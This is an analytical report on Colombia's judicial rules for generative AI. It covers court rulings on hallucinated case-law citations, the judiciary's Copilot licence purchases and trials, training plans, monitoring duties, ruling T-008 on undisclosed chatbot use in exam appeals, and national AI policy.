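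The Corte Suprema de Justicia's *STC17832-2025* (2025), a tutela ruling of 5 November, shows how the first route works. A creditor in Sincelejo was trying to collect a debt through the courts. Colombian law lets a court end such a case as abandoned after two years of inactivity, and this one had been inactive since January 2022. At 9:37 a.m. on 11 July 2024, the creditor asked the court to seize part of the debtor's pay. At 3:08 p.m. the same day, the debtor asked the court to close the case.

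The first court refused to close the case. On 25 August 2025 the Sincelejo tribunal reversed that decision, holding that the creditor's request could not interrupt a period that had already expired. It supported this with quotations from two Supreme Court rulings, STC13560-2023 and STC4734-2025.

Both rulings exist and deal with abandonment, but neither contains the passage that the tribunal quoted. The first has a similar sentence, which the tribunal had reworded. The tribunal cited the second for its crucial point, that only a step within the two years counts, but the Supreme Court found no such passage there. According to the Supreme Court's summary of her claim, the creditor had complained about how the tribunal applied the two-year rule. The court found the false quotations when it looked up the sources.

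The Corte Suprema de Justicia did not establish that anyone had used AI, and its ruling contains no finding on where the quotations came from. The tribunal defended its order as lawful. The quotations resemble typical AI hallucinations, but they could also be careless summaries that someone later put in quotation marks. The court quoted ruling T-323's warnings about hallucinations and held that the duty to verify sources applies in every context. Three months later, in AC739-2026, it listed the case among examples of courts using AI, which goes further than the evidence in the original ruling.

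The court did not apply the Agreement either. It relied on the duty to give reasons in the General Procedural Code and the right to due process. It set the order aside, gave the tribunal 48 hours from notification to decide the appeal again, and told the Council and the judicial school to circulate the ruling. It did not decide whether the case had been abandoned, and it did not refer anyone for discipline.

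Padilla's judgment also contained a false legal reference, but it remained valid because his own analysis was enough to support the result, whereas the tribunal's order was set aside because its conclusion rested entirely on the quotations. Validity therefore depends on how much of the reasoning relies on the false source. A missing disclosure note would probably not void a judgment whose reasons are otherwise sound, since the Constitutional Court let Padilla's stand despite finding his disclosure incomplete.

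### The fine for a lawyer

The Agreement does not bind lawyers, but one lawyer has faced heavier consequences for false citations than anyone in the Sincelejo case. In AC739-2026, he asked the Supreme Court to review a judgment from Villavicencio. His brief cited six Supreme Court rulings that did not exist and two real Constitutional Court rulings for points they do not contain. One of the real rulings is about sewerage, and the other is about police discipline and personal data.

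The court warned him in November 2025 and let him correct the brief. His new version added four more non-existent rulings, with case numbers, dates, magistrates' names and quotations, which brought the total to ten. He first blamed a transcription error. After the court's records office reported that it could find none of the ten, he admitted that the mistakes might have come from an AI program.

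On 13 February 2026 the Corte Suprema de Justicia fined him 15 monthly minimum wages for reckless litigation and sent the file to Bogotá's disciplinary commission. The General Procedural Code allows fines of 10 to 50 monthly minimum wages. The court set the fine near the minimum because it had not previously warned lawyers about generative AI, but it counted against him that he had repeated the conduct after a warning. The court added that future cases could bring much heavier penalties.

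The court derived the duty to verify from lawyers' existing obligations of good faith and diligence. It held that the duty applies whatever tool a lawyer uses, but that lawyers must take more care with generative AI because it is well known to invent sources. The court was less strict than article 10 on disclosure, expecting lawyers to be able to identify AI-assisted content "when relevant".

False citations also affect a brief differently from a judgment, which needs real reasons to be valid. A brief is only a request, and the judge must apply the correct law whatever the lawyer cites, so the court held that judges should normally ignore the false source and decide on the merits. Rejecting the brief outright would punish a client who usually has no control over the citations, so the penalty falls on the lawyer instead.

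The Sincelejo tribunal's order was set aside but nobody there was fined, while the lawyer was fined under rules that don't mention AI. The difference is partly procedural. The code lets a court fine a lawyer in the case before it, whereas the tutela was brought to correct a decision, and a separate authority disciplines judges. The difference may still look unfair to lawyers, particularly because judges have had detailed instructions on verification since December 2024.

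### Evidence on compliance

No published figures show how often officials have complied with articles 6 to 10 since the Agreement took effect. The surveys that Gutiérrez and Peralta analysed predate the rules, so they can serve only as a baseline. The court cases do not show how common compliance is either, because they came to light through an upload error or a check of quotations, and thousands of other decisions have not been examined.

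Counting disclosure notes would help a little, but a low number could mean either that few officials use generative AI or that many hide it. It would be more informative to run an anonymous survey that repeated the 2024 questions and also asked users whether they had checked the output and disclosed their use of AI.

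## The Council's own AI systems and national AI policy

Article 15 of the Agreement makes the Council's technology office, the Digital Transformation Unit (Unidad de Transformación Digital e Informática), responsible for monitoring how officials use AI across the courts. Articles 11 and 12 also put it in charge of choosing and testing the judiciary's own tools. The Unit's biggest purchase so far is Microsoft 365 Copilot, a generative assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. By spring 2026 the Council had 6,851 Copilot licences.

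### Rules for choosing tools

Article 11 covers institutional projects based on generative AI. In it, the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura forbids project teams to train models on personal or confidential data and requires security controls suited to each system. If users will have to enter personal data, the team must carry out a privacy impact analysis. The analysis examines the effects on users and third parties and leads to recommendations on whether to adopt the tool and how to limit the risks.

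Other duties are much weaker. The Unit must "analyse" whether to adopt tools that have undergone an algorithmic impact analysis, which looks for risks to fundamental rights. It must "evaluate" whether to choose tools with more transparent training data, and give priority to suppliers that allow audits. A team that considered an auditable tool and then bought an opaque one could argue that it had complied. Article 11 also doesn't specify who should carry out the impact analysis, so the supplier's own analysis might be enough.

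Two of the preferences conflict. The Unit should avoid depending on particular suppliers and favour in-house development, but it should also give priority to tools that work with the judiciary's existing systems. Those systems are largely Microsoft's, so Copilot fits them easily, and every court that builds its routines around Copilot makes it harder to change supplier later.

### What to test first

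Article 12 lists the uses that the Unit should test first. Many are clerical, such as allocating cases, scheduling, classifying files, transcribing hearings, searching case law and anonymising documents. The Unit should also test tools that support judicial work, for example by following a line of precedent or identifying repetitive claims, provided they do not create content, interpret facts or texts, or solve cases. The list also includes correcting and summarising text, which a person must review.

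The limit on support tools is stricter than article 4, which lets an individual judge use AI to help generate arguments. The difference makes sense because an error in a shared system can recur in thousands of files. But the Unit may also test uses that are not on the list, if it identifies them or officials request them.

Case allocation is classed as a clerical task, but it needs more care than that suggests. Unlike random distribution, a system that sent certain claims to certain courts for reasons nobody could inspect would threaten the guarantee of the natural judge.

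Article 12 also calls for the Unit to study generative tools that specialise in legislation and case law. Such a tool might help judges more than the general assistant the Council bought first, because searching for case law was the most common use in the 2024 surveys.

### From 50 donated licences to 6,851

The Consejo Superior de la Judicatura's *Formato resumen de estudios previos*, a purchase study from late 2025, sets out the case for buying Copilot and describes three trials. Microsoft donated 25 licences for a trial by administrative staff in July and August 2024, and another 25 for a trial by judges, magistrates and drafting staff from October to December. The Council bought 124 more for a trial from March to May 2025, which included the high courts. The first two trials began before the Agreement was issued.

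The largest reported benefit was in writing minutes. Staff needed two to three hours to write a set of minutes by hand, and 15 to 20 minutes with Copilot. The study reports a saving of 22 hours a month per user. To save that much at those speeds, a user would have to produce about ten sets of minutes a month. That may be realistic for a busy clerk but probably not for the average licence holder. Users recorded their own times, and it is unclear whether they included the checking that article 9 requires.

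The approval figures are even weaker. The study presents an 88% positive rating as a finding of all three trials, but its table attributes the figure to the first. That trial had only 25 licences, so 88% would be 22 people if every user answered. Only 44% used Copilot every day.

The Unit considered buying up to 15,889 licences but settled on a total of 6,851, the smallest of its three options, partly because the consultancy Gartner advised starting with the groups most likely to benefit. The Council already had 230 licences, mostly in the high courts and central offices, including 29 at the Constitutional Court and 28 at the National Judicial Discipline Commission. The supplier Noventiq's delivery record, *Acta entrega licenciamiento Microsoft* (2025), lists the other 6,621, valid from 1 February to 31 May 2026. The budget for those four months was up to 2.54 billion pesos, or about 96,000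 pesos per licence per month.

Municipal and circuit courts now hold about 70% of the Copilot licences, according to the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura's April 2026 study for the next purchase (*Formato resumen de estudios previos*). On 13 March, six weeks after the large batch became valid, Microsoft's system counted 6,411 active users. This count includes anyone who had interacted with Copilot in the previous 28 days, so it doesn't measure how much the tool helped them. The April study repeats the time-savings figures from the small trials.

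The same study proposed renewing all 6,851 licences until 31 May 2027. On 5 May 2026 the Council authorised spending of up to 121.9 billion pesos on Microsoft subscriptions of every kind (Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, *Resolución PCSJSR26-106*, 2026). The resolution does not name Copilot.

### What Copilot changes for officials

Because the Council supplies Copilot, article 5 allows licence holders to use it for tasks outside article 4's list, such as writing a first draft of a judgment. The limits in article 8 still apply.

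The purchase also supports the lenient reading of item 2 of article 8, the rule against opaque tools, although a purchase study cannot settle what a regulation means. The Consejo Superior de la Judicatura matched Copilot to specific permitted uses, including transcribing hearings (group 4.2) and preparing preliminary summaries of facts and testimony (group 4.3), so it evidently does not think item 2 rules out a commercial assistant for these tasks.

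The Consejo Superior de la Judicatura states that Copilot runs inside the judiciary's own Microsoft environment, shows users only what they have permission to see, and does not send data to outside models for training. If that is right, a judge in a pension case can use it to summarise neighbours' testimony without breaching the ban on tools that reuse personal data.

Article 11 still requires a privacy impact analysis for a tool used in this way. The 2025 study's justification for the purchase covers productivity, demand and security but mentions neither a privacy nor an algorithmic impact analysis. The Council may have done both separately. If so, they would be worth publishing, because an individual judge has no practical way to test Microsoft's assurances.

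The judiciary has about one Copilot licence for every eight of its main Microsoft accounts. In the July 2024 survey, 62% of respondents wanted an institutional licence for generative AI, which means that many people who want a licence probably don't have one. They are still supposed to avoid free chatbots, but some will presumably use them anyway.

### Training

Article 13 requires the judicial school, working with the Unit, to add AI to the judiciary's training plan. The courses must take account of people's jobs, backgrounds and existing knowledge, and include some form of evaluation.

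The Escuela Judicial Rodrigo Lara Bonilla's undated *Ruta aprendizaje para el plan de capacitación digital* sets out 15 hours of training, most of it built around Copilot. Officials start with four hours online on what the tool does and how to write prompts. A seven-hour workshop in their region then covers structured prompts, checking results and quality control. The last four hours are a panel discussion on AI in judicial decisions, including case law, responsibility and data protection.

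The workshops are the part of the training most likely to change how people work, but few people can attend. The school planned 32 workshops with 800 places in total, based on a minimum of 25 people each, with 325 places in the second half of 2026 and 475 in the first half of 2027. Even if every place went to a licence holder, fewer than one in eight licence holders would attend. Some courts would have had Copilot for a year or more before a workshop was held in their region, although article 7 makes officials responsible for getting training before they use a tool.

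The online sessions could reach many more people. So could open events such as the national discussion on AI and digital case management, to which the Escuela Judicial Rodrigo Lara Bonilla invited all judicial staff in April 2026 (*Circular EJC26-28*, 2026). But the numbers of places and invitations don't show how many people were trained. The evaluation also looks limited for the most difficult subject, since the panel ends with just one question, about which criterion participants found most relevant and why.

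### Reporting and follow-up

Article 14 requires officials to tell the Unit about AI projects in their offices, suggest changes to the guidelines and report suspected malfunctions. Occasional use by one person does not count as a project. Officials must also report likely negative effects "for the judiciary". Read literally, this excludes harm that falls only on a litigant, though a tool that harms litigants will usually harm the courts' reputation too.

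Article 15 requires the Unit to regularly collect information from users, report on how the courts are using AI, support promising projects and build alliances like the one with UNESCO. The Unit must also write practical recommendations on prompts and on how to interpret providers' terms of use. The guidance on terms of use could save thousands of officials from each having to interpret the same contract.

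The article sets no deadlines, and it requires the Unit to prepare and present reports but not to publish them. In Ruling T-323, the Constitutional Court had asked for more, including published monitoring results. The Unit also ran the Copilot trials, recommended the purchase and assigns the licences, which puts it in an awkward position when it reports on how well AI is working. An outside evaluation of a sample of courts would be more credible than another report by the Unit.

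Microsoft's administration system gives the Unit information that the 2024 surveys lacked. It records when each named user last used Copilot and in which program. Comparing those records with the number of disclosure notes could give a rough idea of how much AI use goes undeclared. The Unit would have to compare them in aggregate, because a central office that tracked individual judges' working habits could threaten their independence. The records also cannot show whether someone used Copilot for a judgment or an email.

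The Agreement is in force and mandatory, according to the Universidad de los Andes' *Guidelines for the Respectful, Responsible, Safe, and Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an undated entry in its register of AI policies.

### The candidates' appeals and ruling T-008

The judicial school has itself faced a complaint about undisclosed AI. It runs the course that candidates must pass in the competition for judge and magistrate posts. On 21 June 2024 it published exam results for 3,047 candidates, of whom 1,504 did not reach the pass mark of 800. Many appealed, and between 28 October and 7 November the school issued individual decisions that raised some scores, in one case to 799. Sixty candidates then filed tutelas, which the Constitutional Court reviewed together in *T-008 de 2026* (2026).

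The complaint about AI concerned the school's answers to the appeals, not the June exam results. The school issued those answers after ruling T-323 but before the Agreement, so the candidates relied on the ruling. They argued that the school had not disclosed its use of AI or kept a human in control.

The candidates' best evidence was in the school's answer on question 57, from a module on judicial argument and evidence. It contained what looked like a prompt asking for the correct option, reasons for it and an explanation of why the other options were wrong. The reply that followed began with "Certainly". The candidates also ran the decisions through AI detectors, which rated 86 to 93% of the content as machine-generated. Those scores add little, because universities and civil society experts told the Court that detectors are unreliable and that drafts, prompts and version histories are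 better evidence.

The school at first denied that anyone had used AI. It later told the Court that any use of AI was limited to a check during the appeals. The consortium that designed the exam for the school said that the prompt was used to verify an answer, but also that it did not know of any staff using such tools. These accounts are hard to reconcile. The leftover prompt makes it very likely that someone used a chatbot for question 57, though it doesn't show whether a person had already settled the answer. Either way, the school gave candidates the text as its reasons for rejecting their arguments, without telling them where it came from.

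On 30 January 2026 the Corte Constitucional held the tutelas inadmissible, without deciding whether the school had misused AI. Candidates can challenge such decisions in the administrative courts, and nearly all of them had already done so. The Court accepted that the AI question was new and could affect fundamental rights, but held that this did not justify bypassing those courts. It upheld the four judgments that rejected the tutelas and overturned the four that granted them. The judges who granted them had relied mainly on faulty questions and vague reasons, so they had not resolved the AI question either.

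The Agreement would now cover a similar case more clearly. It binds the judiciary's administrators as well as its judges, so the school would have to disclose its use of AI under article 10. Its coverage of contractors is weaker, because article 11 regulates companies that supply AI tools but does not mention a contractor that uses a chatbot while doing other work for the Council. The school would still be responsible for any decision it signed.

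### National AI policy

The Agreement predates CONPES 4144, the national AI policy that Colombia's economic and social policy council adopted for the executive branch in early 2025. The Consejo Superior de la Judicatura took the Agreement's definitions mainly from UNESCO, the OECD and the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice. The Agreement does not mention any national AI policy or the AI roadmap that the science ministry published in 2024.

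The executive cannot direct the Council through a policy. Article 257 of the Constitution empowers the Council to issue the regulations the courts need to work efficiently, and the Agreement cites this power. This separation also matters to litigants, because the government is a party to many lawsuits and should not choose the tools judges use to read its arguments.

CONPES 4144 and the Agreement both cover ethics, data, skills and risk. A ministry and the Council may both have to decide, for example, what to require of an AI supplier or how to train staff to check AI output. They can share audits and training materials, but neither has to follow the other's conclusions.

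The executive has more practical influence over purchasing. The Council buys Copilot under a scheme run by Colombia Compra Eficiente, the national procurement agency. El Espectador's *Gobierno busca integrar la IA a la contratación estatal* (2026) reported that in November 2026, under the government that took office in August, the agency had a draft guide to using AI in public contracting. The guide might affect how the Council buys licences, but it is about contracting rather than judging.

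A law passed by Congress would have much more effect. The Council's power under article 257 extends only to matters that the legislature has not regulated, so a statute on AI in the courts would override any conflicting part of the Agreement. In September and October 2025, executive bodies told the Corte Constitucional that Colombia had no specific AI law, no protocol for using AI in administrative decisions, no national register of models, no audit standards and no channels for reporting problems. At that point, court staff had far more detailed instructions on AI than ministry officials did.

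The national ombudsman's office urged the Court to require clear explanations, audit records and quick ways to correct errors when public bodies use AI. The inspector general's office reported no record of complaints about generative AI in administrative decisions. That may only be because people rarely know when an official has used it; the candidates in this case found out because someone forgot to delete a prompt.
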